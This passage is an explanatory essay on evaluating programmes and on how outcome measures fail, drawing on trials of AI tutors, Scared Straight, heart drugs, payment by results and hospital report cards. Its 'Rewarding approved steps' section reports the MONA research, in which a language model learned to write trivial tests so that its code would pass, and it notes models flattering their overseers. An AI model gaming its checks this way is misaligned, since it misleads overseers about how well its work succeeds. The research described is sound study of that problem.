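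Researchers can combine the two designs, which helps when they have few units to randomise. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let university instructors design their own AI teaching aids, such as practice tutors and simulated business meetings. They randomly assigned classes to start using them immediately or a term later, then compared how much each class's exam results had changed from earlier years. Scores in proctored exams without AI improved by 0.32 standard deviations more in the classes that started immediately (interval 0.06 to 0.59). They excluded classes whose exams allowed AI or whose teaching arrangements had changed. This makes the scores comparable, but excluding classes after randomisation could unbalance the groups if the AI classes changed more often.

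In a survey, 16 times as many students said the AI aids had improved their experience as said the aids had worsened it. But the universities' ordinary course evaluations showed no detectable improvement over the control classes. As in the Cambridge-Somerville study, asking people whether something had helped them gave a more favorable result than comparing them with a control group.

### A prison visit and a wellness programme

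In the 1970s, men serving life sentences in a New Jersey prison began telling visiting teenagers lurid stories of life inside to scare them away from crime. A 1979 television documentary about the programme, Scared Straight, reported that 16 of 17 young visitors (94%) had stayed out of trouble for three months. It gave no figure for similar teenagers who had not visited. *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reports that more than 30 jurisdictions soon copied the idea. It appealed to people who wanted to get tough on crime, gave prisoners a way to be useful, and cost less than a dollar per person in one Maryland version.

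A randomised trial of the New Jersey programme, published in 1982, found that participants were more likely to be arrested than the control group. Petrosino and colleagues found nine trials of such visits, covering 946 young people in eight American states between 1967 and 1992. Their Cochrane review, *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, pooled the seven trials with usable official records of offending and reported an odds ratio of 1.68, with a confidence interval from 1.20 to 2.36. If 30 of every 100 teenagers would have offended without a visit, that ratio implies about 42 would with one.

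The trials are old and most were small. Two also had weaknesses in how they randomised participants or how many they lost. Leaving those two out gave the same ratio of 1.68, with a wider confidence interval that still excluded a ratio of 1, which would mean no effect. The evidence of harm is therefore fairly solid, although it doesn't explain why the visits backfired.

The review also had limited influence. In 2003, a year after its first edition, the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring Chicago's schools to set up prison tours for pupils at risk of offending. The producer of the original film later made a television series that became the highest-rated programme in its channel's history. Like the original film, a 1999 sequel had reported that most participants, in this case 10 of 12, stayed out of trouble for three months, and it too had no comparison group.

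American employers offer workplace wellness programmes to more than 50 million workers, with health checks and classes meant to cut medical bills and absence. Many earlier studies had found savings. In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2018) set up a programme at the University of Illinois and randomly assigned nearly 5,000 employees to be eligible or not. Just over 56% of the eligible employees took part.

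The participants had lower medical spending and healthier habits than the non-participants in the year before the programme began. When the researchers compared the two groups afterwards, as many earlier studies had done, the programme appeared to work, mostly because of these existing differences. But when they compared everyone who was eligible with everyone who was not, they found no significant effect in the first year on medical spending, health behaviour, productivity or how healthy people said they were.

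This null result is much more informative than the city's because the confidence intervals were narrow enough to rule out 83% of the earlier estimates for medical spending and absence. The programme did get more people screened for health problems, so an employer that tracked screenings would have judged it a success. Jones and colleagues add that it might still save an employer money by attracting and keeping staff who were already healthy, though that would not make anybody healthier.

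This kind of selection still affects reported results for new products. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor that schools in Deer Valley, Arizona, offered to 6,000 pupils. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all, but they may have been more willing to practise. Accelerate, the organisation that commissioned the study, hopes to fund a randomised trial to find out whether the tutor caused the difference.

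### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors whose stated purpose was to help students learn through individual support. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) covers remedial mathematics sessions in Tennessee that used the practice website Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Liu, Sweet and colleagues' *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* covers a study assistant at the University of Maryland. The table shows effects in standard deviations.

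| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units randomised | 48 classrooms | 53 school grades | 30 instructors |
| Students | 1,763 | About 2,500 | 2,379 |
| Duration | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| Outcome | Outside mathematics test | District mathematics test | Final course grade |
| Effect | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 in sections of the same course, −0.29 overall |
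| Use of the tutor | 69% of students had at least 12 hours | Median student messaged it on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever used it |

The Sierra Leone result has an interval from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, so the benefit could be tiny or very large. Google was testing its own product, but it preregistered the trial and hired an outside firm to score the tests without knowing which classes had used the tutor. Google and Fab AI equate the gain over eight weeks to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of extra progress. The equivalent is that large because the conversion implies that students in comparable countries ordinarily progress by only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year.

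Pupils who started behind benefited less than average, which matters to anyone hoping to help them. The benefit rose by about 0.2 for each standard deviation of mathematical skill a pupil started with. On that estimate, a pupil one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, and one the same distance below gained about 0.06.

The result in Tennessee depended as much on the control group as on the tutor. Pupils in the control group continued their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software. The trial therefore estimates what schools gain by switching to Khan Academy with Khanmigo, not what the AI adds to Khan Academy. Oreopoulos and Low think the AI may have added little, because the gains were about what earlier research would predict from the same amount of practice without it. The median pupil messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the sessions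 in which they made a mistake. At roughly $15 per pupil a year, the package may still be good value.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the organisation's founder, Sal Khan, focuses on a larger gain of 0.14, the implied effect of a full year of active participation. This figure adjusts for assigned pupils who had left the remedial sessions, and it comes only from the second, more successful year. The same calculation for both years gives 0.09. The calculation assumes that pupils who left got no lasting benefit from their earlier sessions, so even 0.09 may be too high. A district deciding whether to buy the programme for everyone in its remedial classes should start with 0.06 to 0.08, although the larger figures aren't false.

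The Maryland result is the hardest to believe. If the assistant harmed only the 15% of students who used it, their grades would have to fall by 0.37 / 0.15, or about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. Most users asked it for information or explanations, and about 40% used it in only one session. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that such a large effect from so little use is implausible on its face. He also points out that only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its tutoring mode, which guides students towards an answer instead of supplying it.

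Access could have harmed students who never opened the assistant, for instance if their instructors changed how they taught once it was available. Chance is at least as good an explanation. The university drew lots among 30 instructors, not 2,379 students, and instructors set and mark their own exams. A few strict graders in one group could produce much of the difference. The overall estimate of −0.29 was not significant at the usual 5% level.

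The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, co-wrote the study and had asked for the trial before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. She said the trial had produced no clear findings, according to *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026), and the university is holding back the wider launch. The evidence is weak and does not establish that the assistant lowers grades, but the decision was sensible because the trial gave the university no reason to think that the assistant raises them.

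The results can't rank the three tutors, because the students, subjects and comparison lessons all differed. In Sierra Leone, teachers set the goals of each lesson, put pupils in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. In Maryland, using the assistant was optional and students mostly ignored it. A school that buys an AI tutor because one worked in Port Loko District doesn't get the teaching that was part of what Google and Fab AI tested.

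### The heart drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

Each of these trials measured learning soon after the lessons, although students presumably want to remember the mathematics for years. Medical researchers are also tempted to measure early. A *surrogate endpoint* is an early or easy measurement that replaces the result patients care about, such as whether a tumour shrinks instead of how long the patient lives. Using one lets a trial finish years sooner, with far fewer patients.

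In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that people who had many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them widely in the belief that they would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief. It first gave each patient a drug, then randomised only those whose extra beats the drug had suppressed, so the treatment had already worked in every randomised patient as measured by the surrogate, extra heartbeats.

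*Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports that, over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

8.3% − 3.5% = 4.8 percentage points

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, caused most of the extra deaths. The organisers had stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989.

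Extra beats did predict death, as had long been observed. But they were largely a sign of a damaged heart, and removing them did not repair the damage. The drugs could also provoke lethal rhythms, a danger that counting extra beats did not detect. This is the causal mechanism of Goodhart's law, and it led to harm here without anyone gaming the measure. No doctor could have discovered the harm by watching patients, since some heart attack survivors die whatever their doctor prescribes.

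Validating a surrogate therefore takes more than a correlation between the surrogate and survival. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard, under which the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome. Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment the patient had should not improve the forecast. The heart drugs fail this standard badly, because patients in both groups had extra beats that the drugs could suppress, yet those who stayed on a drug died more than twice as often.

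Few surrogates could meet Prentice's standard exactly, and a single trial can seldom prove that one does. Statisticians now more often gather many randomised trials that measured both results, and plot the effect on the true outcome against the effect on the surrogate:

effect on survival = a + b × effect on surrogate + error

If the points lie close to a line, a new drug's effect on the surrogate can be used to predict its effect on survival. The prediction is most reliable for drugs that work the same way as those already tested, because a new type of drug may have a side effect that the surrogate doesn't reflect. The city could validate its six-month placement rate the same way, by checking across many randomised trials whether training courses that raise the rate also raise earnings years later. Showing that people with a job at six months earn more later would not be enough.

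Regulators sometimes accept a surrogate before anyone has validated it, because dying patients can't wait. The US Food and Drug Administration's accelerated approval programme lets companies sell drugs for serious conditions if the drugs improve a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff, 2024) looked at 46 uses of cancer drugs approved this way between 2013 and 2017. More than five years after approval, only 20 had been shown to help patients live longer or better.

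The agency had nonetheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, in some cases after a confirming trial that itself relied on a surrogate, such as the time before a tumour grows. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still undecided. Some of the other 26 uses may still help patients, since a missing or inconclusive trial doesn't prove failure any more than the city's 2 points did. But patients had been taking those drugs for years without anyone knowing whether the drugs helped.

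### Rossi's iron law

After seeing many disappointing evaluations, the American sociologist Peter Rossi proposed an "iron law" in *The Iron Law of Evaluation and Other Metallic Rules* (1987), which states that the expected net impact of any large social programme is zero. His "stainless steel law" adds that the better designed a study is, the more likely it is to find no net impact. The wellness research fits this second law, since the apparent savings disappeared when researchers used random assignment.

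Taken literally, the iron law is false. Li and colleagues cite a review of randomised trials in schools in which the median effect was a gain of 0.10 standard deviations. If the true effects averaged zero, about half the results should have been negative. Unpublished failures may account for some of that gain, but probably not all of it. In *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies* (2020), Nathaniel Hendren and Ben Sprung-Keyser compared 133 American policies and found that spending on the health and education of poor children had often repaid its whole cost to the government. Scared Straight is also an exception to the law, because it did harm.

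Some of the null results behind the reputation of Rossi's law may also come from studies too weak to detect a real effect. If a hundred cities each ran a trial like the invented one, and every course truly added 2 points, about 85 of the trials would find no significant effect. Measuring too early can also hide an effect. In *What Works?* (2018), David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 studies of employment programmes. On average, the effects were close to zero in the first year and became more positive two or three years after the programme ended, especially for programmes that taught skills. An evaluation that stops at six months is therefore likely to find little or no effect, as Rossi's law predicts.

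The law is more useful as a starting guess, and it can help the council with its undecided 2 points. Suppose that the effects of courses like this one average zero, as Rossi would expect, but vary from course to course with a standard deviation of 3 points. The trial's estimate is then a noisy score, and the formula for regressional error applies, with v equal to the variance of the trial's error divided by the variance of the true effects:

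v = 2.2² / 3² ≈ 0.53

expected effect = 2 / (1 + 0.53) ≈ 1.3 points

On these assumptions, the course has about a 77% chance of doing some good, but only about a 2% chance of reaching the 5 points the council asked for. If the council kept to its rule, it would stop paying £500 a place for jobs at six months. It might reasonably wait for the two-year earnings before closing the course, since the benefits of training tend to appear then, and the people who lost the lottery already provide a comparison group.

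## How outcome measures fail, and what protects them

A city cannot run a randomised trial every year, so most of the time it has to manage its training course using results it can count. In *goodhart as epistemologist*, Dan Davies advises measuring the right thing, as a thermostat does. He notes that central banks used to target the money supply but now mostly target inflation directly. Davies even thinks "teaching to the test" is misnamed, because the real fault is setting a test that leaves out what pupils are supposed to learn.

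His advice deals with proxies only loosely connected to the goal. But judging by actual outcomes is also harder for a training firm paid by results than for a thermostat. On a sunny afternoon the room may reach 20°C with the heater off, which does no harm because nobody pays the heater by the degree. The heater also cannot move to a warmer room, and its effect shows within minutes. The training firm can be paid for results that outside conditions produced. It can also pick people who would do well anyway, and its real effects may take years to appear.

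### Families who might have improved anyway

In April 2012 the British government launched the Troubled Families programme, which had £448 million to "turn around" 120,000 families in England. Councils chose families with problems such as crime, truancy and unemployment, and the government paid the councils for each family that improved. The payments were for results that people cared about, so the programme largely followed Davies's advice.

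According to the payment records, councils almost reached the target of 120,000 families. *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme* (Day, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) compared families in the programme with similar families outside it, using official records that covered about a quarter of the 120,000. It found no consistent effect on employment, benefit claims, school attendance or child welfare. A separate survey also found no effect on work, attendance or antisocial behaviour, although families in the programme were more confident that their worst problems were behind them.

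The payment records and the evaluation can both be right, because councils counted outcomes and the evaluators estimated the effect. Families' troubles come and go, and some families no longer qualified for help by the time a council contacted them. Suppose that in any school term a family has a 20% chance of an improvement that earns a payment, whatever the council does. Over nine terms, its chance of at least one such improvement is

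1 − 0.8⁹ = 0.87

A council that took no action could claim payment for almost nine families in ten. The government reduced its payments by a sixth to allow for results that would have happened anyway, but it based the reduction on employment schemes and ignored natural fluctuations in truancy and crime.

The target of 120,000 families came from an estimate of how many had at least five of seven disadvantages, such as bad housing or a parent's long-term illness. The programme used different criteria, and nobody knew how many families met them. Most councils nonetheless found and claimed for almost exactly their share of the target.

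The evaluation does not prove that the programme achieved nothing, because the data were poor and about 70% of the surveyed families were still receiving help when interviewed. But Day and colleagues would have expected at least some early signs of progress towards work, and found almost none.

A redesigned programme ran from 2015 to 2020, and its evaluators followed families for longer. The *National evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme 2015-2020* (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, 2019) reported several benefits compared with a matched group.

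| Outcome | Programme | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Children in care, 19–24 months after joining | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Young people convicted within 24 months | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| Young people sentenced to custody within 24 months | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Adults sentenced to custody within 24 months | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Adults claiming Jobseeker's Allowance, 19–24 months after joining | 9.3% | 10.5% |

There was no clear effect on employment. The ministry estimated that each £1 spent produced £2.28 of benefits, or £1.94 without counting the fall in Jobseeker's Allowance claims. The ministry was judging its own programme, and matching cannot rule out unrecorded differences between the groups. Still, keeping eight more children in every thousand out of care is a believable and valuable result. Nobody could have detected it by counting families "turned around", because every effect in the table is 1.2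 percentage points or less.

### Picking people who will do well

Suppose one applicant for the city's course has an 80% chance of finding work without it and an 82% chance with it. Another has a 20% chance without it and 35% with it. The course would do far more for the second applicant, but a firm that earns a bonus for each placement will prefer the first.

Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, more than 600 American training centres faced a similar incentive. A centre whose trainees met targets for employment and wages could add as much as 20% to 30% to its regular budget. In *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2002), Heckman, Heinrich and Smith looked for this kind of selection, which they call *cream skimming*.

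The evidence that staff did this is mixed. In Tennessee, 70.7% of trainees found jobs, and one study estimated that 61.6% would have if eligible people had joined at random. But staff may not account for the whole difference, because people also decide for themselves whether to join, and some of those eligible had never heard of the programme. In Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers favoured the applicants with the worst prospects, apparently because they wanted to help the neediest. Barnow and Smith (2004) reviewed the research in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* and concluded that such incentives led to cream skimming and failed to raise the average benefit of training.

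Cream skimming, where it happened, seems to have wasted less than the example of the two applicants suggests. Heckman and colleagues used a randomised trial at 16 centres to estimate how the benefit of training varied with what people would have earned without it. For women, the benefit was roughly the same from the 20th to the 90th percentile and zero below the 20th, assuming that training did not change anyone's rank in earnings. Picking more employable women therefore cost little in total earnings, and the main objection is that people in greater need missed out.

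The timing of the measures was a bigger problem. Heckman and colleagues divided trainees into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age and schooling. They then compared how well each group did on leaving the programme, or three months later, with how much the programme had raised its earnings over 18 and 30 months. The correlation was close to zero and sometimes negative. One likely reason is that training encourages some people to continue their education, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later.

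The centres' targets were for jobs and wages, which the programme existed to improve, but they were still almost no guide to the programme's effect. Officials had practical reasons for not rewarding the effect itself, since estimating it takes years, costs a lot and leads to arguments about method.

### Surgeons and their sickest patients

A common answer to cream skimming is *risk adjustment*, which compares each person's result with the one predicted for them. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients had been, and both also published figures for individual surgeons.

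Patient survival is one of the most important outcomes to measure, but surgeons can improve their survival rates by turning away patients who are sicker than their records suggest. They can identify these patients because an examination reveals things that databases don't record. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said that, because of report cards on patient deaths, they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

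Earlier studies had found that death rates among New York's bypass patients had fallen sharply. That could happen without any surgeon improving, if the sickest patients no longer had surgery. Dranove and colleagues therefore studied all elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had an operation, because hospitals can't choose who has a heart attack. They compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere between 1987 and 1994.

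After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were about 4% to 5% healthier, judged by their previous hospital care, but heart attack patients were no healthier. Bypass surgery became more common among healthier heart attack patients but not among sicker ones. Among the sicker patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 percentage points in one version of the analysis, but the change was not significant in another. Hospital spending rose for both groups.

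The one clear benefit of the report cards was that sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which probably gave them better care. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the policy did more harm than good in its first few years. Their data end in 1994, so they do not show whether surgeons later improved enough for the benefits to outweigh the harm.

### Did readmission penalties cost lives?

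American researchers disagree about a more recent policy of this kind. In 2010 the government announced that Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, would pay less to hospitals whose patients returned unusually often within 30 days. The penalties began in October 2012 and at first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. A hospital can avoid them by giving better care or by refusing to readmit patients who need it.

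Medical Xpress (2017) reported a study of 115,245 heart failure patients at 416 hospitals, in which readmissions fell after the policy began but deaths rose. The study used a clinical registry, which, according to Stanford Health Care, let researchers adjust in detail for how ill the patients were. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern in 8.3 million hospital stays. Deaths within 30 days of discharge for heart failure were already rising before the policy was announced, by 0.27 percentage points between two periods, but they rose by 0.49 points after the announcement and by 0.52 points after the penalties began. Deaths after pneumonia also rose faster, while deaths after heart attacks did not. Most of the increase was among patients who had not been readmitted,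 as one would expect if hospitals were turning sick people away.

But the number of deaths after discharge also depends on when hospitals send patients home. A patient who goes home on the seventh day and dies on the eighth would have counted as a hospital death when stays were longer. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) reports that between 2006 and 2014, deaths from pneumonia in hospital fell from 5.3% to 4.0%, while deaths within 30 days of discharge rose from 7.6% to 8.6%. The combined rate stayed at about 13.2%. Wadhera and colleagues avoided this problem by counting deaths within 45 days of *admission*, and found no significant increase for any of the three conditions after the penalties began.

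Khera and colleagues also found no significant change in the trend of deaths after discharge, either at the announcement or when the penalties started. Heart failure deaths had already been rising since 2007. The monthly rise in the heart failure death rate went from 0.004 to 0.010 percentage points after the announcement, which could be chance or a small harm from the policy.

These studies all depend on a guess about how national death rates would have moved without the policy. Gupta's *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2021) relied less on such a guess because it compared hospitals that had more to lose from the penalties with hospitals that had less. It estimated that hospitals' responses to the penalties accounted for two-thirds of the fall in readmissions and also reduced deaths from heart attacks. About half of the fall in readmissions came from better care, and the rest came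 from hospitals being more selective about which returning patients they admitted. The policy may still have killed people with heart failure, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that it saved heart attack patients. Either way, the fall in readmissions overstated how much care had improved.

### Honest outcomes that mislead

Outcomes can mislead even if nobody selects patients or alters records. If a hundred equally good surgeons each operate on 100 patients, and each patient has a 3% chance of dying, about five of the surgeons will lose nobody and about eight will lose six or more. A newspaper ranking would make some of them look excellent and others incompetent, although they differed only in luck.

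Efforts to prevent rare disasters are even harder to judge by results. If the managers of a chemical plant skip inspections and raise the yearly chance of an explosion from 0.1% to 1%, they still have a 90% chance of going ten years without one, compared with 99% for careful managers. Ten years without an explosion are therefore only weak evidence that the managers are careful. An evaluator would learn much more from spending an hour with the inspection log.

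Some effects fall on people nobody counts, such as residents who miss out on a job because one of the city's trainees got it. Counting more people helps, but someone first has to suspect who might be harmed.

People also read too much into outcomes when they judge decisions. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a 55-year-old man with heart disease. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His doctor decides to operate. If the figure of 70 applies to patients who survive surgery, the man can expect on average to live to

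0.92 × 70 + 0.08 × 55 = 68.8

If an operation is a good bet, it remains one even if the patient dies. Students rated a doctor's decision to operate more highly when they read that the patient had survived, even though they knew everything the doctor had known. Baron and Hershey found the same bias across five studies of medical decisions and gambles. Students who were asked whether the outcome should affect their ratings thought it should not, but it did.

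Outside the laboratory, a bad outcome can be fair evidence of a bad decision, because an observer seldom knows what the doctor knew. One death shows very little, but a surgeon who loses many more patients than expected, year after year, deserves an investigation.

Intentions and methods still matter, although they are poor evidence of a programme's effect. They matter for assigning blame. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled it does the same damage as one who does it on purpose, but only the second deserves punishment. They also help predict what people will do in new conditions. The first nurse will give the right drug once the pharmacy fixes its labels. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the same laboratory test as cars without cheating software, but anyone who knew the software's purpose could have predicted their high emissions on the road.

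### Rewarding approved steps

For a similar reason, some AI researchers want to judge a model's methods during training. A model rewarded for the final result may learn a plan that scores well in a way that nobody understands well enough to object to. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes training the model on each step separately. An overseer, either a person or another AI system, scores each step by how useful it seems for the future, and must do so without waiting to see how the step turns out.

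In one experiment at Google DeepMind, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for tests that were correct, and another for passing them. Suppose that correct tests earn 1 point, and that the model's code passes thorough tests half the time and trivial tests always:

thorough tests: 1 + 0.5 = 1.5

trivial tests: 1 + 1 = 2

Ordinary training credits the first step with the total reward, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA gives the first step only its own reward. Trivial and nontrivial tests then both earn 1 point, so trivial tests no longer have an advantage, and an overseer can add points for tests that look useful.

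The real models behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on good tests that the researchers had kept out of training. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote much better code.

MONA has a serious drawback, because a model cannot learn a brilliant plan that its overseer fails to recognise. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a game that included a move top players first took for a blunder. An overseer scoring that move in advance would probably have given it a low score. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

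The method also doesn't stop a model from cheating within a single step, for example by flattering the user. The model has an incentive to make the overseer think well of each step, too. If the overseer's approval depends on how earlier steps turned out, the original problem can return. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves more generally that rewarding steps preserves the best final result only when the actions that earn the highest total step reward are also the best for the outcome. A score based only on the latest information can fail to meet this condition, because something the model learned earlier may have changed which action is best.

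The city would face the same limit if it paid trainers for lessons that an inspector approved. Trainers would then have no incentive to pick easy applicants. But if the inspector's idea of a good lesson were wrong, they would give approved lessons that helped nobody.

### Safeguards and their costs

Outcomes are still worth measuring despite these problems, which several safeguards reduce. Each safeguard protects against only some failures.

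| Safeguard | What it protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | Flattering comparisons chosen by the people in charge | Fees, delay and less inside knowledge |
| Random audits | False records | Inspectors' time |
| Held-back measures | Effort that improves only the rewarded number | A second set of measurements |
| Counter-metrics | Harm outside the target | More data, and disputes over how to weigh it |
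| Preregistration | Picking the best result afterwards | Less freedom to follow up surprises |
| Separating evaluation from pay | Gaming and cream skimming | A weaker reason to improve |
| Limits on optimisation pressure | Selecting for luck and error | Some real gains |
| End dates | Failures that continue by default | The loss of some good programmes |

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a test of a reform that made auditors more independent. For a random group of factories, the authorities assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors falsely passed far fewer factories, and the factories then polluted less. Because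 the changes were made together, the experiment cannot separate the effect of independence from that of the rechecks.

Benjamin Olken tested audits alone in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), a randomised experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Some villages learned in advance that the chance of a government audit of their project had risen from the usual 4% to 100%. Unexplained spending fell by 8 percentage points, but officials' relatives got more of the project jobs, which suggests that some officials switched to favouritism that auditors were less likely to catch. Audits can also protect the people being audited. Michigan Medicine's *Missing Medicare data alters hospital penalties, study finds* describes research that found incomplete records had made readmission penalties too harsh for some hospitals.

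A measure that isn't used for rewards or penalties can reveal false gains on one that is, as the unseen programming tests did in the MONA experiment. In the 1990s, Chicago began making pupils repeat a grade and putting schools on probation for poor test scores. Brian Jacob's *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005) reports that scores on the tests that counted rose sharply, but younger pupils did no better on a separate state test that carried no penalties. Any test leaves something out, including the better one Davies might say Chicago should have used, and a second test helps to show what. The second test stops being useful for this once a school's future depends on it.

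Counter-metrics are different because managers are supposed to watch them. Khera and colleagues call deaths the "balancing measure" for readmissions, since a hospital that cuts readmissions by refusing care should see more deaths. In that dispute, the counter-metric revealed a possible harm but did not settle whether the policy was to blame. Counter-metrics also protect only against harms that someone has thought of. Bristol Eye Hospital would have needed a measure of delayed follow-up appointments before its patients started to lose their sight.

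The evidence for preregistration is suggestive. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), by Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, examined large heart and lung trials funded by the US government. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Only 2 of the 25 published later did, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance. Better standard care may have made it harder for new treatments to show a benefit, but this is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

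If an evaluation doesn't affect anyone's money or reputation, people have no reason to game it, but they may also have much less reason to act on it. The blog Healthcare Economist (2012) concludes from two studies that private report cards neither improve quality nor change which patients surgeons accept, while public ones do both. English hospitals also cut their waiting times under the threat of sanctions. A city could compromise by basing part of its training firm's pay on job placements and using a separate study, which doesn't affect that pay, to decide how to change the course.

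It could also pay only for jobs that would not otherwise have existed. Day and colleagues think Troubled Families should have followed a British pilot scheme on reoffending, which paid only for results significantly better than those of a comparable programme. This avoids paying for jobs that trainees would have found anyway, but it makes the payment depend heavily on luck. If the city's course raises the employment rate of 1,000 trainees by 2 percentage points, and each extra job is worth £10,000, the firm should earn £200,000. With the lottery the city ran, the standard error of that sum is £220,000, so a small firm could do good work and still go bankrupt.

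The same uncertainty is a reason to limit optimisation pressure. The city could set a reasonable standard for training firms and choose by lottery among those that meet it, instead of funding only the highest scorers. It would lose some of the benefit of choosing better firms, but the firms would have less to gain from pushing their scores higher, and the lottery would help an evaluator compare them. The best evidence for such limits comes from AI training, where the quality of a model's answers peaked and then fell as developers optimised harder against a reward model. Comparable evidence from public programmes is scarce.

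An end date deals with the course that continues every year because nobody has a reason to close it. In 1976 Colorado passed a law that abolished certain state agencies on a fixed date unless legislators renewed them, and many other states copied it. Several states later dropped or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few important agencies. An end date needs to come with a good evaluation, because otherwise supporters can just restate the purpose when the deadline arrives.

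A deadline can close a course that works if the evaluation is too small to detect the benefit reliably. Suppose the council will close its course unless a trial with 1,000 people in each group finds a statistically significant benefit. A course that truly adds 5 points, the gain the council asked for, would fail that test more than a third of the time. With 3,000 people in each group, it would fail about 2% of the time. The council should therefore decide how large a trial it can afford before it sets the date, and allow enough years for the benefits to appear.
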